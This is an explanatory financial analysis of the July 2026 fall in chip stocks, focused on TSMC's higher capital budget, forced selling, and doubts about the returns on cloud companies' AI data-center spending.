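Some shareholders had less choice about selling. Investors who borrow to buy shares usually pledge them to the lender. If the price falls too far, the lender demands more cash (a margin call), and investors who don't have it must sell. Those sales can lower prices further and set off margin calls for other borrowers.

This worried South Korea's financial regulator enough that it announced curbs on high-risk exchange-traded funds on 16 July. Dow Jones Newswires (2026) reported that individual investors there were borrowing to chase profits. On 28 July the Kospi closed down nearly 11%. *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that trading had halted automatically for the eighth time that year.

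The trouble in South Korea's market could spread to TSMC through foreign funds that own chip stocks in both countries, or just through fear. Adam Lin, an analyst at Moore Securities Investment Consulting in Taiwan, said that investors sold TSMC on 17 July because they expected forced selling in South Korea to hurt technology stocks elsewhere. He saw nothing wrong with TSMC's business. This is one analyst's view of why others sold, but TSMC's quick recovery relative to the rest of the Taiex is consistent with it.

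Taiwanese investors had borrowed comparatively little. Loans for buying shares on the main Taipei market stood at NT$545.5 billion on 28 July, or 0.37% of the market's value, according to *Market Volatility and the Disconnect from Fundamentals* (Liu, 2026). Liu, an economist writing for the Taiwan Stock Exchange, concluded that local margin loans posed no systemic risk and blamed international investors who were reducing their debts. The exchange has an interest in calming investors, and the 0.37% excludes other forms of leverage, such as futures.

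Local investors who had bought shares with borrowed money added to the selling later. On 29 July, nearly two weeks after TSMC's worst day, margin balances in Taiwan fell by NT$52.1 billion, a record for one day. That was a large part of the outstanding loans but small compared with daily trading of around NT$1 trillion. Foreign investors' record sales on 17 July were more than three times as large as the fall in margin balances, although the sales figures don't show how many of those investors were repaying loans.

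The best-documented forced seller was Situational Awareness, a US hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which had gained 439% after fees by the end of June. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026), citing press reports, put its leverage at up to four times. At that level, $1 of investors' money supports $4 of shares, so a 21% fall in the shares wipes out 84 cents of that dollar. The fund also had short positions, which gain when prices fall, so its actual loss could have been smaller.

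The investment firm Situational Awareness sold all its publicly traded shares in one block to Citadel, another investment firm, before New York opened on 30 July. Yardeni QuickTakes described Situational Awareness as a $45 billion fund, while SpotGamma valued the portfolio at $20 billion. Hedgeweek reported that the fund had large positions in the memory makers Micron and Sandisk.

This sale came too late to explain TSMC's fall on 16 and 17 July. It may have made the final days of the rout worse if the fund was already selling or other traders had guessed it would have to sell. Selling the whole portfolio to one buyer put less pressure on prices than selling on the open market would have.

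### Oil, interest rates and Chinese competition

The United States and Iran resumed air strikes in July, and Brent crude oil reached $85 a barrel by 17 July. Oil passed $100 the following week, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares tumble on crude price spike, AI bubble concerns* (2026). Expensive oil raises inflation, and central banks may respond by raising interest rates. The Bank of Korea raised its rate on 16 July for the first time since 2023. Futures prices on 17 July implied a 52% chance of a US rate increase in September.

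Higher interest rates most hurt shares whose value depends on profits many years away. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at a rate of 5%, but $56 at 6%. Higher rates also make it more expensive to borrow for data centers.

Rates and oil were probably a secondary cause. Chip stocks fell 12% at the start of July, just as a weak American jobs report was reducing the odds of a rate increase. On 16 July, with the fighting in its second week, most other American stocks barely moved. The evidence for rates and oil is stronger on 24 July, when TSMC fell 2.29% the day after oil rose above $100. Even then, the Taipei analyst who blamed oil and interest rates also mentioned fears that cloud companies were spending too much on AI.

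Torres (2026), in *Semis Get Crushed on China Competition Fears, Slowdown Angst*, attributed the selling on 17 July partly to worries about Moonshot, a Chinese company whose AI models compete with American ones. Cheaper models might reduce chip orders. But the chip index lost only 1.6% that day, much less than on the day before, and Micron and Sandisk were rising that afternoon, so Moonshot can explain at most a small part of the month's losses.

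On 27 July the Chinese memory maker CXMT rose 466% on its first day of trading in Shanghai. A Chinese company was also reported to have begun mass-producing advanced machines for printing chip patterns. Matt Bryson, an analyst at the broker Wedbush, told Roytburg that Chinese chipmakers had been able to use such machines for years, so making them in China would not change what the chipmakers could produce. Both stories mattered more to memory companies than to TSMC. On 28 July, TSMC fell half as much as the rest of the Taiex.

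### How the slide ended

On the morning of 29 July the chip index was still falling, down more than 4%, according to 第一财经's *费城半导体指数跌超4%* (2026). It rose 8.19% the next day and about 0.1% on 31 July, so almost all of its end-of-month rally came in one session. Without those two days' gains, it would have lost about 27% in July instead of 21%.

Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts record one-day point gain as TSMC hits 10% limit* (2026) quotes an analyst who credited strong results from Microsoft and Amazon with easing concerns about AI investment. Microsoft reported on the evening of 29 July, so its results could have helped the chip index in New York on 30 July. Amazon reported a day later, too late to affect that gain but in time for Taipei's session on 31 July.

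The end of Situational Awareness's forced sale may have helped too. Traders no longer had to worry about when the fund would sell, and the firm that now owned its shares was under no pressure to sell them. Microsoft's results and the block sale came within hours of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Individual investors also put a record $12 billion into chip funds in the last week of July.

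Many investors in Taipei were unprepared for the recovery. On 30 July, before New York's rally, the Taiex swung by more than 1,700 points and closed below 40,000. Chen Yi-kuang, the chairman of Fubon Securities Investment Services, said that much of the forced selling was probably over but that a rapid rebound was unlikely. The next day the Taiex rose 3,186.45 points, its largest gain ever, and TSMC contributed 1,760 points of that. TSMC closed at its daily upper limit of NT$2,425, so some buyers might have paid more if the limit had allowed it.

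## Why higher capital spending can lower a chipmaker's share price

On 16 July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. The range in January was $52 billion to $56 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 'very nervous' about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*, and in April TSMC said it would spend close to the top of that. The new midpoint of $62 billion was 16% above the analysts' consensus before the results, which Qasim and Tyagi put at $53.6 billion. It was about 11% above $56 billion, so part of the surprise arose because analysts had forecast less than TSMC told them in April.

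The Miami Herald's *TSMC hikes 2026 guidance as AI demand outpaces capacity* (2026) attributes the fall in the shares to this budget. It says investors accepted that the quarter was good, but worried that TSMC would spend the money now and see the cash return much later, and that overseas factories would reduce its margins in the meantime. Qasim and Tyagi also blamed the budget, along with management's comments on margins. Neither article names an investor who sold for these reasons. The reasoning is ordinary finance, though, and TSMC's accounts are detailed enough to test it.

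### The Arizona plan

TSMC also promised another $100 billion for Arizona, where it will build packaging plants and factories for 2-nanometer and later processes. Chan (2026) wrote in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion to help the U.S* that this appeared to bring TSMC's American pledges to $265 billion, a total the company's investor relations director also gave on the July call.

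The $100 billion has no fixed schedule. When two analysts asked for one, C.C. Wei said TSMC had a plan but the pace would depend on the market and on customers, according to LSEG's transcript. He expected four or more additional factories. The spending would average $10 billion a year over ten years or $20 billion a year over five, so investors can infer little from the pledge about any one year's budget. The US government will also bear some of the cost, as TSMC's Arizona subsidiary can apply for a credit worth 35% of its qualifying investments, up from 25% before 2026.

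### More machines or more expensive machines

Wei said the most important reason for the higher budget was rising demand, and the second was inflation, because TSMC was paying more for its tools. He didn't say how much of the increase each explained. He gave these reasons when Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked what had changed since January. Earlier, when Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether equipment suppliers' price increases had played a part, Wei had replied that everything was related to AI.

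It matters a lot to shareholders whether higher spending buys more machines or only covers higher prices. Suppose TSMC plans to buy 100 machines at $100 million each, and the bill then rises by 15%. If the extra money buys 15 more machines at the old price, TSMC can make and sell more chips. If each machine now costs $115 million instead, TSMC makes the same number of chips at a higher cost per chip, and shareholders lose unless it can charge customers more.

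Demand probably explains most of the increase. TSMC's factories were 96.6% full in the second quarter, and it was adding three 3-nanometer factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Customers were also paying to reserve capacity. TSMC held NT$234 billion of these payments at the end of June, up from NT$190 billion six months earlier. The long-term part had more than doubled. TSMC may have to refund some of this money, but customers who expected plenty of spare capacity would have little reason to pay it.

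### Cash leaves first

TSMC (2026) calculates free cash flow by subtracting capital spending from the cash its operations bring in:

| NT$ billion | Second quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operating activities | 497.07 | 698.97 | 783.36 |
| Capital spending | 297.22 | 350.76 | 496.00 |
| Free cash flow | 199.85 | 348.21 | 287.36 |

Free cash flow fell by NT$60.9 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second because TSMC paid NT$188.2 billion of its NT$189.7 billion first-half income tax in the second quarter. If it had paid half in each quarter, free cash flow would have risen from about NT$255 billion to about NT$381 billion. Free cash flow was 44% higher than in the second quarter of 2025, which is a fairer comparison.

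TSMC added NT$963 billion of property and equipment in the first half but paid out only NT$847 billion. Most of the difference was unpaid bills from contractors and equipment suppliers, and paying them will reduce free cash flow in later quarters.

TSMC spent US$26.8 billion in the first half, which leaves US$33.2 billion to US$37.2 billion for the second half. That is at least 24% more than in the first half but only 6% to 18% above the second quarter's pace, so most of the acceleration had already happened when TSMC announced it.

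TSMC's likely capital spending of $62 billion in 2026 is about 36% of the $171.6 billion in sales that analysts forecast after the results. Before the results, they expected $53.6 billion of spending on about $165 billion of sales, or 32%. Sales forecasts rose by about $7 billion, while likely capital spending rose by more than $8 billion. TSMC keeps only part of each extra dollar of sales, so analysts had to lower their free cash flow forecasts even though they raised their profit forecasts.

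### Depreciation follows

Profit forecasts could rise because the new equipment had barely begun to reduce profit. According to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, the company spreads the cost of machinery evenly over 5 years and the cost of buildings over 10 to 20, starting only when they are ready for use. At the end of June, TSMC had NT$1,033 billion of factories and equipment that were not yet reducing profit because they were still under construction or being installed. That was about a quarter of the value of all its property, plant and equipment.

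The extra $8 billion in the 2026 budget (the difference between the old and new midpoints) adds less to yearly depreciation than one might expect. Buildings made up about a fifth of the assets that TSMC brought into use in the first half. With the same mix, the extra spending would consist of:

- $6.4 billion of equipment, which adds $1.28 billion a year for five years
- $1.6 billion of buildings, which add $0.08 billion to $0.16 billion a year for 10 to 20 years

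The total charge is about $1.4 billion a year at first, or 0.8% of forecast sales for 2026. Even if TSMC spent all the money on machinery, the charge would be only $1.6 billion a year.

TSMC's whole capital spending program matters more than the latest increase. Its profits in early 2026 benefited from the delay between spending and depreciation. In the first half, depreciation was NT$359.5 billion, almost the same as a year earlier, while revenue grew 36%. Depreciation in production costs fell from 18.8% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 14.5% a year later, which accounts for 4.4 of the 9.1 percentage points by which gross margin improved.

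Depreciation has started to catch up with capital spending. Together with amortization, it rose 20% between the first and second quarters of 2026. If TSMC kept spending NT$496 billion a quarter for many years, quarterly depreciation would eventually approach that amount, about two and a half times its present level. If sales stayed at the second quarter's level and other costs didn't change, gross margin would then fall from 67.7% to about 46%. TSMC expects sales to grow, but the calculation shows how much its margin depends on that growth.

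### The cost stays if orders fall

Depreciation doesn't fall when a machine stands idle. The effect on gross margin depends on which other costs TSMC could cut. If k is the new output divided by the old, then

gross margin = 1 − (fixed costs + k × variable costs) ÷ (k × revenue)

The table below illustrates how the second quarter's results would change if factory use fell from 96.6% to 86.6%, which makes k about 0.896. It is not a forecast, and it assumes that prices and the mix of chips stay the same.

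| Production costs that stay fixed | Gross margin | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation only (NT$184 billion) | 66.0% | −1.7 points |
| Depreciation and staff costs (NT$261 billion) | 65.3% | −2.4 points |
| All production costs (NT$410 billion) | 64.0% | −3.7 points |

A ten-point drop in factory use in mid-2026 would have cut TSMC's revenue by 10% and its gross profit by 13% to 15%. This would have been painful but manageable, mainly because TSMC earns so much on each wafer. In September, Il Sole 24 Ore's *La scommessa di Tsmc, maggiori investimenti senza ridurre i margini* (2026) ("TSMC's bet: more investment without reducing margins") warned that AI demand below estimates could crush TSMC's profitability. The mid-2026 drop would not have done so, but a shortfall a few years later could be much more damaging, because TSMC would by then be depreciating all the factories it is now building.

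Free cash flow might fall less than profit in such a slump, because TSMC has already paid for its existing machines and could order fewer new ones. But it arranges purchases well in advance, so its spending would probably take some time to fall.

### The 2-nanometer process and overseas factories

Management also expects the rapid increase in 2-nanometer production to take 3 to 4 percentage points off gross margin in the second half of 2026, even if orders don't fall. A new process is expensive at first because the machines are already depreciating while output is still small. Part of this reduction is therefore the depreciation described above, so adding the two together would count that part twice.

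TSMC expects strong demand and cost savings to offset part of the loss. The midpoint of its third-quarter forecast was 66%, only 1.7 points below the second-quarter result.

Overseas factories cost more to run than those in Taiwan. TSMC forecasts that over the next several years they will reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. It left this forecast unchanged in July even though it had just added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona. The overseas factories had already lowered the second quarter's gross margin, which was 67.7%, so if the forecast is right, they should reduce it by roughly one more point.

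That smaller loss, from higher costs in Arizona, may deserve more attention from investors because it could last as long as the factories do, while the 2-nanometer effect should shrink as output grows. One percentage point of gross margin on $171.6 billion of sales is $1.7 billion a year, slightly more than the depreciation from the whole increase in the 2026 budget.

### How much of the share price was at stake

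In theory, a share is worth all the free cash flow the company will produce for its owner, with later cash counting for less. A delay therefore lowers the share's value even if every factory eventually fills up. TSMC used a discount rate of 9.5% a year when it checked the value of some of its assets at the end of 2025. At that rate, if the first cash arrives after one year, $8 billion of equipment that works for five years must bring in about $2.1 billion a year before tax to pay for itself. If the cash starts two years later, the equipment must bring in about $2.5 billion a year.

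These amounts are small relative to TSMC's market value, which was about $2 trillion at the closing price on 16 July. If TSMC had wasted the extra $8 billion, shareholders would have lost 0.4% of that value. Wasting the entire $100 billion for Arizona would have cost them 5%, before counting the American credit or the years over which TSMC will spend the money. The ADR fell by 2.3% or 4% that day, and the Taipei shares fell by 7.3% the next.

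The direct cost of the higher 2026 budget can't justify such falls. The budget could justify them only if investors took it as a sign of something larger, such as higher spending in later years. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang gave no figure, but said spending would rise even more over the next three years, compared with the past three, than TSMC had previously indicated. Investors might also have worried that AI demand would fail just as the factories opened, which would affect nearly all of TSMC's profits and not only the return on the last $8 billion. Selling across the whole chip sector, which had little to do with TSMC's budget, explains the rest of the falls.

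### The case for spending more

Huang told analysts that higher capital spending at TSMC always goes with greater opportunities for growth in the following years. But TSMC raises its budget when it expects more orders, so the two would go together even if some of the spending were wasteful. Wei acknowledged this risk in January, when he said he was "very nervous" and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC.

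TSMC can afford its 2026 capital budget. At the end of June it held $110 billion in cash and securities, or about $78 billion after subtracting its debts, which is more than the budget. It can also borrow cheaply, and in July it issued five-year bonds in Taiwan at 2.03%. Shareholders will receive dividends of NT$24 per share in 2026, up from NT$18 in 2025, and TSMC expects to pay more in 2027. The 2026 dividends come to about NT$622 billion, a little over half of the free cash flow from the four quarters to June. TSMC is therefore unlikely to need to cut its dividend or sell new shares to build the new factories, though this doesn't prove that they will earn a good return.

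TSMC announced its last big expansion in April 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, when it said it would spend $100 billion over three years. Demand for phones and personal computers then slumped. TSMC's revenue reached about $76 billion in 2022 but fell to about $69 billion in 2023, and its gross margin dropped from nearly 60% to about 54%. The shares fell well before sales did, losing more than 40% between January and October 2022, although rising interest rates were also hurting technology stocks in general.

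TSMC's claim looks much better over a longer period. Revenue recovered to about $90 billion in 2024 and reached $122 billion in 2025. By March 2024 the shares were back near their January 2022 peak, at NT$689, and in July 2026 they traded at more than three times that price. Investors who sold because of the 2021 plan avoided a bad year but missed large gains if they never bought back in.

This was only partly due to the 2021 plan. Much of the later growth came from AI chips, and few people in 2021 expected so many orders for them. TSMC benefited partly because its factories are somewhat flexible, and it is still converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips. But if AI orders fell, TSMC would struggle to replace them, because high-performance computing now brings in two-thirds of its revenue.

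## Why investors doubted that AI data-center spending would last

TSMC's new factories will pay off only if cloud companies keep buying AI equipment for years, which most analysts expected them to do. Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026), published three days before TSMC's results, cites a BofA Securities forecast that worldwide spending on cloud and AI infrastructure would approach $1.5 trillion by 2027, a rise of 40% to 50% in a year. According to Reuters, much of the anxiety about chip stocks came from what-if scenarios, including one in which cloud companies cut their budgets. Investors had several reasons to imagine such a cut, some much better supported by evidence than others.

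### What the $725 billion includes

The $725 billion figure that TechSpot and Multiplayer.it quoted in July dates from the spring. According to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026), it was the most that four companies planned to spend in 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, $190 billion each at Alphabet and Microsoft, and up to $145 billion at Meta. The Financial Times put their 2025 spending at $410 billion. The $725 billion covers all of the companies' capital spending, most of it for AI data centers.

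Some of the spending increase covers higher component prices and adds no computing capacity. Microsoft's chief financial officer attributed $25 billion of the company's budget, about 13%, to rising memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Meta also cited more expensive components when it raised its spending forecast.

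Other totals differ mainly because they include other companies. A Goldman Sachs note of 7 May, reported by the Miami Herald (2026), adds Oracle and puts the 2026 figure at $755 billion, 83% more than in 2025. Analysts had also raised their consensus forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), citing figures compiled by Reuters.

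### Whether AI earns enough

Critics told ABC News that there was little evidence businesses or ordinary users would get enough value from AI to pay what it costs. They added that the returns had to come within years, because companies couldn't keep spending at this rate for decades. Supporters answered that the internet had also taken time to make money.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored past predictions, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That figure scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so the two companies had not yet earned $100 billion in any twelve months. Expert forecasters had expected them to reach only $90 billion by the end of 2026.

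The cloud companies were also selling more. Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*, reported in May that Microsoft's AI revenue had passed $37 billion a year and that Amazon's cloud business had grown 28%. Google Cloud had more than $460 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to fulfill. Adding Microsoft's figure to Todd's would count some money twice, because AI developers pay cloud companies for computing out of their own revenue.

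It would be a mistake to set $100 billion of yearly revenue directly against $725 billion of spending, since the equipment lasts for years. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, gave the usual life of an AI chip as four to six years and of a data-center building as about 20. Their cost assumptions imply that chips and servers make up roughly 60% of the cost of a new data center. If the whole $725 billion went on AI data centers with that mix, the yearly cost would be:

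| Life of the chips | Chips and servers ($435 billion) | Buildings and power ($290 billion over 20 years) | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $109 billion | $14.5 billion | $123 billion |
| 5 years | $87 billion | $14.5 billion | $102 billion |
| 6 years | $72.5 billion | $14.5 billion | $87 billion |

One year's spending therefore adds about as much yearly cost as OpenAI and Anthropic had in revenue, excluding electricity, staff and interest. The cloud companies also have to recover what they spent in 2025, and they planned to spend more in 2027. But the comparison leaves out what AI adds to advertising at Meta and Google, and what other customers pay for AI computing. AI revenue did not yet justify the spending in July, but it was large enough that a few more years of fast growth could make the spending worthwhile.

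Some of that revenue is weaker evidence of demand than the rest. *Portents Of Doom*, posted on DSHR's Blog on 14 July 2026, argues that AI companies had inflated demand by charging less than their services cost, and could no longer afford to. If so, some customers would leave when prices rose. Revenue shows that people will pay today's prices, which may be too low to pay for the data centers.

### The warnings from the BIS, Man Group and Goldman Sachs

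TNW linked the fall in TSMC's shares to weeks of warnings from three institutions, including the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published on 28 June, suggested that well-run companies might spend too much because each expects only a few winners and is afraid of not being among them.

Companies competing for the same market can overspend as a group even if none of them makes an obvious mistake. Suppose four equally strong companies expect a market to be worth $400 billion, and one of them will win all of it. Each has a one-in-four chance, so each can justify spending up to $100 billion. Together they may spend $400 billion, the market's entire expected value. If the market turns out to be worth only half that, they lose $200 billion between them.

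The BIS economists used a more detailed model that included debt and investments between companies. In the model, the sector's total gain shrank as spending rose, and it could become a loss if AI proved half as productive as hoped. The economists compared the boom with canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. All four were real breakthroughs, but investors put in more than they could earn back, and recessions followed. The comparison is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't help predict when a downturn would come, and the economists chose booms that had ended badly. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who built the model, published a longer study on 14 July, two days before TSMC's results.

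Man Group, a large British hedge fund manager, was more worried about debt. *The AI Bubble*, a paper Kedrosky, Wahi and Preston wrote for its clients, called AI "a boom built on leverage, not adoption". It accepted that the boom was real but argued that its financing was growing faster than any believable growth in the use of AI could support. A June note from the firm, reported by Hedgeweek, found "significant overreach", particularly among risky borrowers that were still spending more cash than they earned. The note said little against Microsoft or Alphabet, whose budgets matter far more to TSMC than those borrowers' do.

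Goldman Sachs questioned the returns on AI spending but did not predict a bust. Its strategists warned on 12 June that depreciation from the spending would weigh on companies' returns, and they left open whether AI income would grow fast enough to make up for it, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *The AI Capex Boom's Hidden Tax on S&P 500 Profitability* (2026). A day earlier, *Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think* (Tan, 2026) reported on a different team at the bank, which was estimating how much would be spent. In that team's most optimistic scenario, cloud companies would spend $1.4 trillion in 2027.

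Other professionals rejected the worry. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the Financial Times that "the AI economy is healthy" and that recent revenue growth justified the spending. *AI Investing* (2026), published on 15 July by the American asset manager PGIM, dismisses concerns about capital spending, bottlenecks and funding, and accepts only the one about AI's effect on software companies. Investment firms often own the shares they discuss, so their confidence is weaker evidence than the sales figures it is based on.

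### Borrowing to build

Cloud companies used to pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses brought in. By 2026 their spending had nearly caught up with that cash. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, fitted growth trends to the accounts of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates,

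years until spending catches up = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capital spending) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

A company that brings in $100 for every $80 it spends would run out of free cash flow in about eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the five companies' combined free cash flow would run out around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on the starting point for the cash flow trend. It estimated that Oracle had already passed that point, Amazon was reaching it, and Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

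Oracle was in the weakest position. In its 2026 fiscal year it spent 174% of its operating cash flow, and its credit rating was one notch above junk. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash.

The companies borrowed to cover the gap. Goldman Sachs (2026) estimated that they issued $108 billion of debt in 2025, equal to 27% of their capital spending. The bank expected debt to pay for about a third of the spending in 2026, or some $250 billion, and 35% in 2027. By 9 July they had issued $194 billion, according to Vontobel's *Reality check for artificial intelligence* (2026). That is more than three-quarters of the year's expected borrowing, so if lenders had suddenly pulled back in July, it would have had little effect on orders for 2026, though it could have affected those for 2027.

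Lenders had become more cautious about AI debt. Zach Ablon of Goldman Sachs said that in the first quarter about 15 insurance companies would each order at least $50 million of 30-year bonds in a big AI deal, but by the end of the second quarter only about half as many did. The extra interest investors demanded on the debt of leading AI companies had nearly doubled in a year, from 0.74 percentage points. Shareholders were wary too. Meta's shares fell 5% to 7% after the Financial Times reported that it might sell new shares to pay for its 2026 spending, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

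These signs suggest that borrowing had become more expensive, but the companies could still raise plenty of money. Ablon's colleague Amanda Lynam said the bank was "not concerned about access to capital". She calculated that the cloud companies could borrow another $510 billion in the American market for highly rated bonds before each became as large a borrower there as the biggest banks. Analysts' forecasts imply capital spending of about $945 billion in 2027. If debt paid for 35% of that, the companies would need to borrow about $330 billion. That is within her limit, but they could not keep borrowing at that rate for many years without exceeding it. She acknowledged that some clients found the limit generous because they already owned so many technology shares.

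Capital Group (2026), another asset manager, also played down the danger. Damien McCann, one of its portfolio managers, said these companies made up only "a sliver" of the highly rated bond market. This is compatible with Ablon's figure that AI accounted for 18% of the new bonds in that market in 2026, because McCann was counting all existing debt. If AI keeps such a large share of new issues, its share of the total will grow.

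TSMC's exposure to tighter credit depends on how much cloud companies could order without borrowing. A company that spends all of its $100 billion in operating cash flow on data centers could spend $123 billion the next year without borrowing if that cash flow grew 23%. To increase its spending by 70% again, to $170 billion, it would need $47 billion from outside. Tighter credit would therefore slow the growth of its orders well before it forced a cut, provided that its main business stayed healthy and it stopped buying back its own shares. Slower growth could still hurt TSMC, which is building factories for orders several years away. Ablon said he was watching for growth in capital spending to slow.

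Weaker borrowers, such as Oracle or a small data-center operator, may have to cut their orders if they can't borrow. The BIS also pointed to data centers that outside companies build and then rent to cloud companies on long leases with exit clauses. If AI disappoints, a cloud company could end its lease, and the owner would still have the debt.

The BIS had sounded less worried in January, when its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) described the risks to financial stability as moderate, though it predicted the same shift from cash to debt. In July the concern spread to the credit rating agencies, when Fitch named an AI market correction as an emerging major credit risk, according to Business Today's *Fitch Global Risk Outlook* (2026).

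### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some of the money that AI developers spend on computing comes from their suppliers. A chip designer or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy chips or computing from it for several years. The BIS calls this circular financing and found that such deals accounted for a sizeable share of the sector's funding and future revenue.

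The invented example below shows how a deal like this can make demand look stronger than it is. An AI developer spends everything it can on chips, and in the second year the chip designer invests $6 billion in the developer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for chips from the developer's own customers | $4 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Investment from the chip designer | 0 | $6 billion | 0 |
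| Chips ordered | $4 billion | $12 billion | $9 billion |

The developer's customers pay it 50% more each year, but its chip orders triple in the second year and fall by a quarter in the third. Someone who looked only at the second year's orders would think demand was growing four times as fast as it was. If that year's chips cost the designer $3 billion to make, it reports a gross profit of $9 billion, but its cash rises by only $3 billion because it gave the developer the other $6 billion.

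A foundry in this example is paid in full every year, since the designer needs real wafers. But in the third year, it has built capacity for $12 billion of chips and receives orders for $9 billion. Circular financing therefore makes TSMC's past sales a less reliable guide to future orders, even though those sales were real.

Investing in a customer can also be good business. If the developer's own sales grow quickly enough, they replace the investment and orders don't fall. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue supports this view, because it comes largely from people and companies that use their products. It is hard to say how much of the chip demand depended on suppliers' money, because the terms of these deals are often secret. The BIS also warned that borrowers might have pledged the same equipment to more than one lender.

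### Cheaper models

Moonshot, the Chinese company that Torres blamed for part of the selling on 17 July, develops the Kimi models, which are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, gives the spread of open models as one reason for July's losses. These models cost less to run and need less infrastructure, so investors wondered whether the best days for chip stocks were over.

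Whether efficient models reduce chip orders depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, here called e. If a new model needs half as much computing for each task and the price of a task also halves, then

new total computing ÷ old total computing = (1/2)^(1 − e)

| Elasticity (e) | Number of tasks | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
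| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | Falls 29% |
| 1 | Twice as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | Rises 41% |

The usual reply to the efficiency argument is that e is above 1, so cheaper AI leads to more computing. In their main forecast, Lee and Greenbaum assumed that buyers would spend the savings from cheaper chips on more computing, but they said this could change as companies paid more attention to the cost of running AI. Goldman's optimistic analysts also pointed to rising demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use.

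Rising use is encouraging but doesn't establish the value of e, because models also became much more capable in 2026 and people might have used them more even at the same price. A high e would ease one doubt but make the warning about subsidized prices more serious, since customers who use far more AI when it gets cheaper will presumably use far less when subsidies end and prices rise.

Open models could also hurt some AI developers and their suppliers without reducing total AI use. If customers switch from OpenAI to a free model, they still need chips, often ones that TSMC makes. But OpenAI would have less revenue to pay for the computing it had promised to buy, and its suppliers might have to find other customers. This is a much stronger reason to worry about particular AI developers than about TSMC.

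### Chips waiting for power

An AI chip can't earn money until it is installed in a building with electricity. The BIS reported growing shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and data centers were also waiting for permits, skilled workers and connections to the power grid. TSMC books revenue when it delivers chips, so its revenue can keep rising for a while even if the chips end up in storage.

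Delays are expensive because newer chips soon make old ones less valuable. Lee and Greenbaum assumed that one of Nvidia's latest processors, with its share of the server, costs $80,500 and draws 3,000 watts, and that cooling and other needs add a fifth to the power used. A data center that uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would hold about 278,000 of these processors, worth $22 billion. If they are useful for five years but go without power for the first, the owner loses about $4.5 billion of their value.

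Lee and Greenbaum thought that delays would normally postpone spending without reducing it much. But they warned that if many projects stalled at once, investors could begin to doubt the demand for AI, and lenders and cloud companies could scale back, even though the original problem was a shortage of electrical transformers. In May they judged that the industry was closer to the normal case, but with little margin for error.

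Shortages can also make demand look stronger than it is. When computing is scarce, companies sign long contracts to secure it, and the BIS warned that this could add to overinvestment. But shortages also slow construction, which makes a sudden glut less likely.

Rental prices are the best evidence against large numbers of idle chips. According to Lee and Greenbaum, customers were still paying enough for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. If many newer chips had been available to rent, the old ones should have become much cheaper. But chips that didn't yet have a building to house them weren't available to rent, so high prices can't rule out a growing stock of them.

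### What the cloud companies reported in late July

Alphabet reported first, in the week after TSMC, and its results gave evidence to both sides. It raised its 2026 capital spending forecast and said spending would "increase significantly" in 2027, according to NewEdge Wealth's *What It Is to Burn (Cash)* (2026). Its free cash flow turned negative, about three quarters earlier than Epoch AI's trend had suggested. Its profit included a $98 billion paper gain on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, which provided no cash for data centers.

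Alphabet's higher spending should have helped chip companies, but Alex Huang, an analyst at Mega International Investment Services in Taipei, told Focus Taiwan on 28 July that fears that AI investment would not generate enough sales had badly hurt the market. He advised investors to watch the remaining results closely because Alphabet's cash flow was negative. Analysts' forecasts of free cash flow had also fallen. Over the month to 27 July, they raised their estimates of the operating cash that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would earn over five years, but raised their estimates of capital spending by more, according to Apollo (2026), an investment firm that helps finance such projects. Chip stocks fell while analysts were predicting more chip orders, so the selling in July can't have been a response to lower spending forecasts.

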